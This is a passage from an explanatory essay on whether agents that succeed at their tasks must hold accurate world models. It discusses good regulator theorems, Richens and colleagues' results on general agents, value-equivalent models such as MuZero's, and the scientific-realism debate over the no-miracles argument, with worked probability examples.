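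His second repair is meant to close that gap by adding a delay. The regulator sees the data, stores a summary M, and only then learns which task it faces. Wentworth assumes that M contains as little information as the best performance allows. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data support different probabilities for the state, the best response to at least one task differs between them. M must then take different values for data that support different probabilities, because some task will require the distinction. It must take the same value for data that support the same probabilities, because distinguishing them would store information that no task requires. So M contains exactly the probabilities of the system's states, in some encoding.

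Suppose the frog tastes the water in the evening and finds out after dark whether it is hungry or ready to lay. It then has to estimate from memory what the pool is worth. To estimate perfectly, it needs as many possible memories as it needed percepts, three for eggs alone and six for eggs and larvae.

The requirement for varied tasks is much more demanding when the frog is unsure which pool it is in. Suppose that one evening it thinks pools 2 and 5 are equally likely. On another, it gives pools 1 and 6 a one-third chance each, and pools 3 and 4 a one-sixth chance each. On both evenings it should expect 1 tadpole if it lays and 2.5 points if it eats. A frog with only these two tasks can therefore store the same thing on both evenings, even though its evidence about the pool is different.

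Every real system is at least slightly suboptimal and wastes some memory. Still, Wentworth's version identifies a condition under which a system needs a model. The system must have to store information before knowing what it will be used for.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, try to reconcile these agents with the theorem by changing the definition of a model. They ask whether an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors respond. A belief here is just a set of states the environment might be in.

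Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator by a set of combined states of agent and environment. Every state in the set must be acceptable, and once the pair enters the set it must never leave. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs.

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater off when the room reaches 25°C and on when it falls to 19°C. If the room warms or cools by one degree a minute, it is between 19°C and 24°C whenever the heater is on, and between 20°C and 25°C whenever the heater is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, and they will never be false. In a room that stays at 21°C by itself, a broken thermostat is also a good regulator, with one belief that never changes.

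Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, which is how they account for agents with no apparent model. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, since the observer decides what counts as acceptable and which set of combined states to use. Because their theorem assumes so little, successful regulation alone is hardly any evidence of a substantial match.

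### Coping with changes to the world

To get a stronger conclusion, we need to require more of the agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) require it to keep doing well after someone intervenes on its environment. They measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done.

Imagine that algae grow thickest in pools that are good for eggs. A frog that lays wherever it sees algae does well, whether the algae help the eggs or just grow well in the same water. Now someone scrapes the algae out of a good pool. The frog should leave if the eggs need the algae, but still lay there if they don't. A frog that chooses well after this intervention, and after many others, has responded correctly to the causal relations, and someone who knew all its choices could work out those relations from them.

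Researchers already knew that an agent with an accurate causal model could find good policies after such changes. Richens and Everitt prove the converse. If an agent has low regret after each intervention in a large enough set, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment, and the approximation becomes exact as regret goes to zero.

This is the strongest of the five kinds of match, so it requires more than doing well in an environment that never changes or surviving a few changes. An animal's ancestors may never have met most of the interventions that would distinguish a cause from something merely correlated with it.

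### Agents that can take on many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which doesn't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

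A goal requires something to happen now, next or eventually. Goals can be combined in a sequence, and the sequence's depth is its number of steps. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must satisfy

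P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time. There is no assumption about how the agent works or how anyone trained it, except that its choices aren't random.

Richens and colleagues prove that we can then approximate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, by giving it different goals. They call these estimates a world model. In the terms used for the frogs' pools, the claim is that the model matches the world's dynamics.

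### Ten pushes at a door

Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens with probability 0.7 at each push and swings shut afterwards. We tell the robot to either beep or flash a light, and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it beeps and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it flashes the light and the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Its first move shows us which one it chose.

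| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | flash |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | flash |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | beep |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | beep |

A perfect robot flashes for every *k* up to 6 and beeps from 7 onwards. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is always close to the average, so we can estimate the probability as 7/10. This works without watching a single push. The estimate isn't exact, because any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741 would produce a switch at 7. (When δ is small, Richens and colleagues subtract half an opening before dividing, which gives 0.65 here.)

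An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.2, it still has to switch at 7, because the worse alternative at 6 or 7 would fall too far short of the better one. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

For a goal of depth *n*, the general bound on the error of the estimate p̂ is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two steps to the goal, getting to the door and getting the result, and the opening signal adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. These are the bounds for our door:

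| Pushes | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even if a robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, we can estimate the probability to within 0.05 from its choices, provided it keeps up that standard over a thousand pushes. But the estimate can be poor for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes on average, the chance of no openings in a hundred pushes would be about 90%, and a perfect robot would make the same choices as if the door were locked. An agent can therefore meet the standard at a given depth without learning about unlikely transitions.

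### Goals that end with the next step

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can succeed even when we can't infer any transition probability from its choices. Suppose an agent's goals concern only the state right after its first action. If pushing opens the door more often than kicking does, a perfect agent pushes. It would do the same whether pushing worked 70% of the time and kicking 40%, or 20% and 10%. More generally, any choices such an agent makes are consistent with an environment where all actions have the same effects, and in that environment any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

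The agent's choices still show that pushing is at least as good as kicking. This establishes a match in order, like the order-preserving frog's, but not in numerical values.

But looking further ahead isn't enough by itself to reveal the probabilities. The paired goals reveal them because each pair is effectively a bet on how often the door opens. One alternative wins if it opens often and the other wins if it doesn't, and we change the odds by changing *k* until the robot switches from one to the other. It's much less surprising that an agent must know the probabilities to win bets on them. The proof needs only *n* of these goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also work. We don't yet know which everyday tasks are among them, and this matters a great deal for applying the theorem to an animal or a commercial robot.

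### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices between simpler alternatives, such as a run of successes and a run of failures.

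With goals of depth up to 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth up to 600, the errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. The method also seems to have recovered the agents' mistakes. For the least experienced group, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.156 to 0.155, probably because the method was already recovering the agents' estimates accurately and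 those estimates were wrong.

### Fixed environments and causes

An agent that can pursue any goal in a fixed environment may still lack the causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt's agents have. Suppose salt and algae change together. A frog could know exactly how likely each combination is tomorrow, whatever it does today, and plan perfectly for any goal. The same probabilities would fit a world where the salt feeds the algae and one where the algae make the water salty. The frog would need to know which world it was in only if someone scraped out the algae. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

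### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the theorem's assumptions that the agent never chooses at random and that it can always see what state it is in.

If the agent can choose at random, the method works only when δ is less than 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to beep or flash wins half the time, because exactly one of the two alternatives comes true. That is at least half the best possible success rate, so a robot that knows nothing about the door can meet the standard for δ = 1/2. When δ is below 1/2, the method still works but is less accurate. For our door with δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from 0.16 to 0.37 for ten pushes, but only from 0.016 to 0.022 for a thousand.

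Strangely, the theorem still holds when states are hidden. Suppose the robot's sensors don't work, so it can't tell one place from another. Because it has no deadline, it can act at random and will eventually push the door ten times. The only decision that requires any knowledge is whether to beep or flash at the start, and to choose correctly, it has to know how often the door opens. Cifuentes points out that the robot may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

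Whether the theorem holds depends on how we state the goals. If they are about what the robot observes, a robot with dead sensors can do as well as possible while having no information about the door, and the theorem fails. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make it fail. An animal's success depends on real food and not on the appearance of food, so in that respect the theorem fits animals. But animals also have to eat before they starve, and that time pressure may make the theorem fail for them.

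Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. For our door, three openings in a row have a chance of 0.343 and one failure has a chance of 0.3, so a perfect robot picks the openings. Four openings in a row have a chance of only 0.240, so the robot picks the failure instead. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.682 and 0.725, a narrower range than we got from counting openings in ten pushes.

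### Whether the agent has the model and uses it

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, however it is trained. Zhu likewise says that we can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model. The conclusion of Richens and colleagues conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal model, because the world is its own best model.

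But a world model, defined by its function, is something a system *uses* to anticipate what will happen. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or has any deeper knowledge of its environment.

Suppose our robot contains only a list, like the look-up table for tic-tac-toe: flash for *k* from 0 to 6, beep for *k* from 7 to 10. The list carries information about the door, since a stiffer door would have required a different list, and we can read 0.7 off it. But the robot never estimates a probability, and it could not answer a question about twenty pushes.

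A list can't plausibly cover everything a general agent does, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. Something more compact has to produce the right answers, and an estimate of 0.7 is an obvious candidate. This argument isn't part of the theorem, however, because the proof needs only *n* goals for each transition, and a list could hold those.

The method avoids the problem that Li and colleagues raised, that someone using arbitrary rules can find a world model in any network. Richens and colleagues fix their procedure in advance, use it for every agent, and give it no access to the environment. If the resulting probabilities are correct, the knowledge must have come from the agent. The procedure's only assumption is the list of states, because we need words like "door" and "open" to state the goals. So this theorem, like Dalla Riva's, doesn't resolve Hoffman's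 doubts about such terms.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover have to be close to the true ones. Older results, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage, assume only that the agent's choices satisfy certain consistency rules. They show that such an agent acts as if it had some set of beliefs and maximized expected utility, but those beliefs could be entirely false. Richens and colleagues note that if they assumed only that the agent acts consistently with its own model, the same procedure would recover that model, whether or not it was accurate.

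### Models that get only the values right

Some artificial agents succeed with models that are wrong about what will happen. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. A value-equivalent model gives the right values for the plans considered, whatever else it gets wrong.

Suppose an action leads equally often to state A, worth 1, or state B, worth 3, but the model predicts that it always leads to state C, worth 2. The action's true average value is also 2, so an agent that plans with this model will rightly choose it over a certain 1.5 and reject it for a certain 2.5. The agent plans perfectly even though the model predicts the wrong next state every time.

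Then the goal changes to "reach B." The action reaches B half the time, but the model predicts that it never will. If another action reaches B one time in ten, and the model predicts this correctly, the agent will choose that action and succeed 10% of the time instead of 50%. By the standard Richens and colleagues use, the agent's δ is at least 0.8.

Many different models get the action's value right for the original goal. Suppose a model gives states A, B and C the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. It gets the value right if *a* + 3*b* + 2*c* = 2. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is true whenever *a* = *b*, so a model can give C any probability if it splits the rest equally between A and B. The goal "Reach B" is worth 1 in state B and 0 elsewhere, so getting its value right requires *b* = 1/2. Then *a* must also be 1/2 and *c* must be 0, so adding this goal rules out every model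 except the true one.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). As the set of plans and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. They saw value equivalence as an advantage, since an agent with limited capacity shouldn't waste it on details that don't affect its decisions.

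Their main example of a successful system was DeepMind's MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020). MuZero plans by searching through possible futures in a model it has learned. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but its internal states are never required to match the board or the screen. In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the performance of an earlier system that had the rules built in.

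*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model does not reliably estimate the value of policies unlike those in its training. MuZero performs well partly because its search concentrates on moves that are likely under its learned policy, and the model is more accurate for those. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, added a training objective that let them turn the model's internal states back into pictures of the game. The model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, and they were better for board games than for Atari games. The system still played well because planning corrected some of the errors.

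MuZero's success is therefore good evidence that its model is accurate about the value of the moves it usually considers. This doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, because winning at Go is a single goal and MuZero's task didn't include betting on how often a particular position would arise.

### Applying the results

These results support different conclusions about a system, depending on what it can do:

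| Result | What the system has to do | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | make an outcome as predictable as possible, with no needless randomness | its responses are a function of the state, perhaps a constant one |
| Wentworth | do as well as possible at varied tasks it learns of later, storing as little as possible | it stores the probabilities of the possible states |
| Virgo and colleagues | stay within acceptable limits from some starting point | an observer can attribute beliefs to it, perhaps trivial ones |
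| Richens and Everitt | have low regret after many different interventions | its policies determine an approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | come within a fixed fraction of the best at long paired goals | its policy determines the transition probabilities approximately |
| Grimm and colleagues | predict the right values for a given set of plans | its model is right about those values |

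Checking the middle column is hard because to measure regret, we have to know how well the best possible agent would have done, and for that we normally need an accurate model of the environment ourselves. Sometimes we could instead run the robot many times and compare its success rate with 100%, the most any agent could achieve. But each run includes ten pushes at the door, so we could use the same runs to count how often it opens. The theorem is therefore useful for learning about the robot, but it doesn't give us a quicker way to learn about the door.

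The network that gave directions in Manhattan was nearly perfect at eventually getting from one point to another. It could do this without a model of every street, because good directions may never use some of them. When 1% of the streets were blocked, which is an intervention of the kind that Richens and Everitt consider, the network's performance collapsed. Their theorem shows that an agent that copes with enough changes must have a causal model. It doesn't follow that the network had no map, because an agent that doesn't cope might have a good model and plan badly with it.

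## Weighing success against other explanations of it

A system's performance is evidence about whether its model is accurate, but it isn't proof either way. Success is stronger evidence of an accurate model when the system would have been less likely to succeed with an inaccurate one.

### Three calculations

Let C be the claim that a model corresponds to the world in some specified respect, and let S be the system's success at a task. Bayes' rule gives the odds on C after the success:

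P(C | S) / P(not C | S) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | not C)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which we assigned before seeing the success. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the success is if the model is accurate.

Suppose a model has a 1% probability of being accurate, and that accurate models succeed 95% of the time and inaccurate ones 5% of the time. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 19, so one success raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of only about 16%. The probability is still low because most models that succeed are inaccurate. Among 10,000 such models, 95 of the 100 accurate ones would succeed, along with 495 of the 9,900 inaccurate ones.

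Now suppose the model passes three tests, and inaccurate models fail them independently. Each success multiplies the odds by 19, which brings them to 6,859 to 99, a probability of about 98.6%. But if the three tests are the same trip across town on three different days, a model that passes one will pass them all, so the second and third successes add no evidence and the probability stays at 16%.

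In the third case, the only alternative to an accurate model is a task-equivalent one. Both are equally likely to succeed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the model is accurate stays at 1% however many tests it passes.

We usually have to consider several alternatives at once. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being accurate, a 1% chance of being inaccurate but task-equivalent, and a 98% chance of being an ordinary inaccurate model, which would pass each test with a probability of 5%.

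| Tests passed | Probability of accuracy, no task-equivalent rival | Probability of accuracy, with a 1% task-equivalent rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 49.6% |

The rival explanation makes little difference after one test, but it keeps the probability that the model corresponds to the world from ever rising above 50%. Further success at the same tasks only rules out models that would eventually fail them.

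How much a frog's success tells us about its encoding depends on the task. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a frog has the order-preserving encoding, and that otherwise it has the payoff-tuned one. If it lays only in good pools, we learn nothing, because a frog with either encoding would do that. But suppose we offer it two different pools at random and see whether it goes to the one with better larvae. An order-preserving frog chooses correctly 90% of the time and a payoff-tuned frog 50% of the time, so each correct choice multiplies the odds that the frog is order-preserving by 1.8. Ten correct choices in a row raise the probability from 1% to about 78%.

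Success can even be evidence against a particular kind of match. When choosing the better of two pools for its eggs, the payoff-tuned frog never makes a mistake, while the order-preserving frog makes one in 2 choices out of 15. Ten correct choices in a row therefore cut the odds that the frog is order-preserving rather than payoff-tuned to about a quarter of what they were.

### Putnam's miracle and van Fraassen's mouse

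Philosophers of science have long debated a question of the same form. Scientific realists believe that the theories of a mature science are typically at least approximately true, including what they say about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle." Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the electron's magnetic moment to better than one part in a billion. Putnam's no-miracles argument is that a false theory would almost never do so well.

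Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories isn't surprising. We could explain why a mouse runs from a cat by saying that the mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy, or by saying that species that didn't cope with their enemies have died out. He argued that theories compete in the same way, and *On the Darwinian explanation of the success of science* (2006) quotes his conclusion that "only the successful theories survive."

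Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they say about observable things is true. For him, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate, without necessarily believing what it says about unobservable things. He still takes claims about unobservable things literally, so a theory about electrons really is about electrons, and may be true.

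*The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* explains that calling a theory true is a stronger claim than calling it empirically adequate, because a true theory must be empirically adequate but an empirically adequate theory may be false. So whatever we observe, a theory's truth can never be more probable than its empirical adequacy. A realist therefore always takes a greater risk of being wrong than a constructive empiricist, and has to show that the risk is small.

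The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes an argument that if two theories agree about everything observable but disagree about what is unobservable, no possible evidence can favour one over the other. The theories are like two world models that do equally well on a set of tasks, except that adding a task can't separate them, because they already agree about every possible observation.

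Magnus and Callender answer that this argument proves either too much or too little, depending on which rival theories count. If any imaginable rival counts, we should also doubt predictions about observable things, because we can always invent a theory that fits every observation so far but predicts something different for tomorrow. If only serious rivals count, we have to look at particular cases. Quantum physics plausibly has several theories that no evidence can distinguish, but we could still believe the many things they agree on.

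### Laudan's successful failures

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) uses the history of science to attack the link between success and truth. He counts a theory as successful if it has explained a variety of things and made correct predictions. Many theories that met this standard were about things that don't exist. Chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat as a fluid called caloric. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract each other.

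Laudan also lists theories that failed for a long time even though they were about real things. Atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and geologists had little success with Wegener's theory of moving continents for about thirty years. These cases show that a theory can be right about what exists and still fail, though they don't show that true theories fail, because these theories were wrong about many details.

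Laudan guesses that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, we could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms don't. Successful theories may usually have been false because success is a poor sign of truth, or because true theories were rare, so this ratio alone doesn't refute the no-miracles argument. Magnus and Callender credit this point to Peter Lewis. In our first calculation, success was 19 times likelier for accurate models, and there were still about five successful inaccurate models for each successful accurate one. The same test would produce Laudan's ratio of six to one if about 0.9% of past theories had been true.

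To find out which, we would have to count the false theories that failed as well as those that succeeded. Nobody has done this, and it isn't clear how anyone could. Magnus and Callender ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given how much it varied over time and between physicists.

### The missing base rate

Colin Howson made the corresponding objection to the no-miracles argument in 2000. The argument uses the likelihood of success for true theories and for false ones but omits the proportion of theories that are true, an error called the base-rate fallacy. In Magnus and Callender's medical example, 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 of the 1,000 will test positive, but only one of them is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease.

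Magnus and Callender also show how an argument can assume the missing number without stating it. They suppose that a current theory has a 90% chance of success, that true theories succeed 95% of the time, and that false ones succeed 5% of the time. A successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true, which seems to support realism strongly. But these figures are consistent only if about 94% of the theories were true to begin with.

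Magnus and Callender argue that the observed success of most theories in mature sciences doesn't show that those theories are true. Scientists chose them largely because they were successful, so nearly all of them would be successful whether or not they were true. Magnus and Callender conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. If we can tell independently how many of our theories are true, we don't need the no-miracles argument, and if we can't, we have to assume that many of them are true in order to make it.

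Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the base rate fallacy charge wrongly assumes theories are picked at random, like patients in a screening programme. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports that Henderson takes the success of science as evidence that scientists tend to select true theories. Critics reply that this doesn't supply the base rate. If scientists are ten times likelier to select a true theory than a false one, but only one candidate in 10,000 is true, about 0.1% of the theories they select will be true.

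Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have a better answer, which Nyström defends. They start from all the theories that scientists have tested in some field, and not from one theory chosen for its success. Let R be the proportion that succeeded, and use it to estimate P(S), the chance that a new theory in the field will succeed. Let *k* be the highest chance of success a false theory could have. Then

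P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T) ≤ P(T) + *k*

where T is the claim that the theory is approximately true. The proportion of true theories must therefore be at least P(S) − *k*. If half the theories in a field succeed and *k* is 5%, at least 45% of them are true.

A successful theory can be more likely true than false even when few theories succeed. Suppose 10% of theories succeed, true theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 5% of the time. Then about 5.3% of theories are true, and a successful one has a 53% chance of being true. If only 1% were true, the success rate would be about 6%, so anyone who claims that must explain why it is 10%.

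The sceptic can explain a high success rate by saying that false theories succeed more than 5% of the time. So Dawid and Hartmann's answer meets Howson's objection but not Laudan's. They use the success rate to work out the base rate, but they have to assume that false theories rarely succeed, which Laudan and van Fraassen dispute. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, sees no realistic hope of saving the argument, though he wrote that before Dawid and Hartmann replied.

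Their method also depends on which theories we count as belonging to the same field. Florian Boge imagines some moderately successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece, and doubts that we should expect a new forecaster to do equally well just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström argues that such doubts don't make the argument fallacious. But someone does have to show that the new theory is relevantly similar to the old ones, and a small field may have too few theories for us to learn much from.

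### What survived of Fresnel's theory

A theory doesn't have to be completely right or completely wrong, and neither does a world model. In the early nineteenth century, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel described light as vibrations in the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid filling all of space. He derived equations for how much light a transparent surface reflects. When light passes straight from a material with refractive index *n*₁ into one with index *n*₂, the reflected fraction is

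((*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂))²

Air has a refractive index of about 1 and ordinary glass about 1.5, so a glass surface reflects about 4% of the light. Later in the century, James Clerk Maxwell described light as oscillating electric and magnetic fields. Physicists eventually gave up the ether, but they can derive the same equations, and so the same 4%, from Maxwell's theory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall used this case in 1989 to argue for structural realism, a position that takes both the no-miracles argument and the history of abandoned theories seriously. It holds that we should believe successful theories' claims about structure but not their claims about the nature of the things that have it. Fresnel was right about how the vibrations in reflected light relate to those in the incoming light, but wrong about what was vibrating.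 His success was no miracle, because his theory matched the world in the respect that its predictions depended on.

Constructive empiricists can accept much of this, since anyone with a light meter can check the 4%. Worrall needs the equations to be right about the unobservable vibrations as well as the brightness they produce. He also has to say which relations the theory gets right, or Newman's objection will reduce his claim to one about how many things there are.

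*Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) raises the broader objection that defences like this one concede too much. One concession is that we know which parts of Fresnel's theory to keep only because we have Maxwell's. To Fresnel's contemporaries, the ether seemed just as necessary as the equations, because they thought a wave had to be a wave in something. If they had tried to believe only the parts responsible for the theory's success, they would probably have kept the ether.

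We face the same difficulty with our current theories. Artificial networks are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can sometimes change one part of a network and see whether it still succeeds.

### Fitted results and novel predictions

Realists often reply to Laudan by requiring a stricter kind of success, in which a theory correctly predicts something that nobody used in constructing it. Fresnel's theory had a famous success of this kind. Siméon Poisson, who believed that light was a stream of particles, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. He thought this was absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

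A successful novel prediction is stronger evidence for a theory than a fitted result, because a false theory is less likely to get a novel prediction right. Suppose a biologist wants a formula for the number of tadpoles at each salinity, and has the figures for our six pools: 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0. A polynomial with powers up to the fifth can pass exactly through any six points with different salinities. The biologist would have found a perfect fit whatever the numbers were, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. At salinity 7 this formula predicts 6 tadpoles, twice as many as in the best pools, even though all the eggs die in pool 6, where the water is slightly less salty.

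Someone who understands how salt damages eggs will predict 0 instead. If that prediction is correct, it is evidence for their account, because they could not have adjusted the account to fit the result.

A century-old measurement can be a good test of a theory if nobody used it to build that theory or to choose that theory over others. The date of an observation doesn't matter in itself, and even a new one can be a bad test. Suppose a hundred false theories make independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of being right. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will be right. If we then throw the others away, its prediction will seem impressive.

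Even a real novel prediction supports only the parts of a theory that it depended on. Poisson's calculation depended on how waves reinforce and cancel each other, but not on what the waves were made of. So Arago's bright spot was good evidence that light behaves like a wave, but very little evidence that it travels through an elastic solid.

### What carries over to animals and machines

The same reasoning applies to the network that gave directions in Manhattan. Training adjusts a network until it does well on its training examples, so an inaccurate network may be almost as likely to do well on them as an accurate one. If an inaccurate network has a 90% chance of doing well and an accurate one has a 95% chance, success raises a 1% probability that the network is accurate to only about 1.1%.

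Success on new trips is better evidence, because training didn't adjust the network to fit them. But new trips that resemble the training trips aren't an independent test, because a patchwork of rules that works for most of the training trips will probably work for them too. Similarly, the network that responded to rulers would keep succeeding on new photographs from the same clinics.

Magnus and Callender distinguish "wholesale" arguments about all of mature science from "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms. In a retail argument, we can often find out the base rate. Physicists looking for the W particle, for example, used independently tested theories to estimate how often other events would look like it.

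Questions about machines are usually retail ones. Researchers can train a thousand networks on the same task, carefully examine a sample, and estimate how many have an accurate model and how often networks with and without one succeed. They could then use success as an easy first test for other networks trained the same way. In the medical example, a cheap first test leaves only 51 of 1,000 people needing a more expensive one. Such estimates are harder to make for animals, because researchers can't rerun a species' evolution a thousand times.

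Constructive empiricism also applies less well here than it might seem to, because van Fraassen's doubts concern unobservable things, and anyone can go and look at the streets of Manhattan. We may still doubt that a network contains an accurate street map, but we need a different reason to doubt it.

### Whether selection explains the success

Van Fraassen's argument about the mouse seems to fit trained networks even better than it fits theories. Developers discard the versions that fail, and training repeatedly favours changes that improve performance. If this explains why a network succeeds, we may not need to say that it has an accurate model.

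Peter Lipton gives the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why everyone in the club has red hair, but not why any particular member does, since that person would have it without joining. Similarly, training and selection explain why the networks people use tend to give good directions, but to explain how one of them gets a traveller from Harlem to Wall Street, we have to describe what it has learned and how that relates to the streets.

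Van Fraassen's own explanation makes a claim about how theories relate to the world, since he says that the surviving theories are those that "latched on to actual regularities in nature." *On the Darwinian explanation of the success of science* reports a reply by James Robert Brown, who accepts that selection explains some aspects of science's success, including how well theories organize known phenomena, but not all of them. Novel predictions are difficult to explain by selection, because nobody could have selected a theory for a result that wasn't yet known.

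If developers keep only the successful networks, we should expect the ones we see to be successful, whatever is inside them. This selection removes one reason for thinking that a successful model must closely match the world. We still need to explain an individual network's success by some relation between its model and the world, but the model might be an accurate map, a patchwork of rules or a value-equivalent model, and two networks with equally good records might succeed for different reasons.

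*The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* argues that scientists themselves reject the type of explanation that realists usually give for science's success, even when no experiment contradicts it. "It works because it's accurate" is a poor explanation if the only evidence of accuracy is that it works. But we can make a more specific claim about a neural network, such as that it plans routes using a coherent street map, and test that claim by blocking a few streets.

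## Testing a learned model by what it does

Researchers can learn a lot about a network's model from its outputs alone. The network's score on its ordinary task is a sensible first test because it takes the least effort. Researchers can then compare the network's answers after different histories, change the conditions, and give it a new task that requires the same model.

### What an ordinary score leaves out

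Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained the networks that give directions in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learns to continue the list. They trained separate networks on three kinds of routes:

- shortest paths (2.9 million routes)
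- noisy shortest paths, which are the shortest after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic (31 million)
- random walks, which wander through the streets (91 million).

All three networks did well at the ordinary task. Between 96% and 99% of their routes connecting new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The turn each network rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time.

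However, a system can nearly always choose legal moves without any information about the current state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full. In more than 99% of positions, every column has room, so a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move.

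### Same place, different routes

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds that we can describe as a finite automaton, a finite list of states with fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where they lead. Street maps and many board games fit this description.

A street has five junctions, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. A car starts at junction 1 and moves one junction east or west at a time, but it can't drive off either end. Junctions 2 and 3 look identical if we check only the next legal moves, because both directions are open. But the car can go west twice from junction 3 and only once from junction 2.

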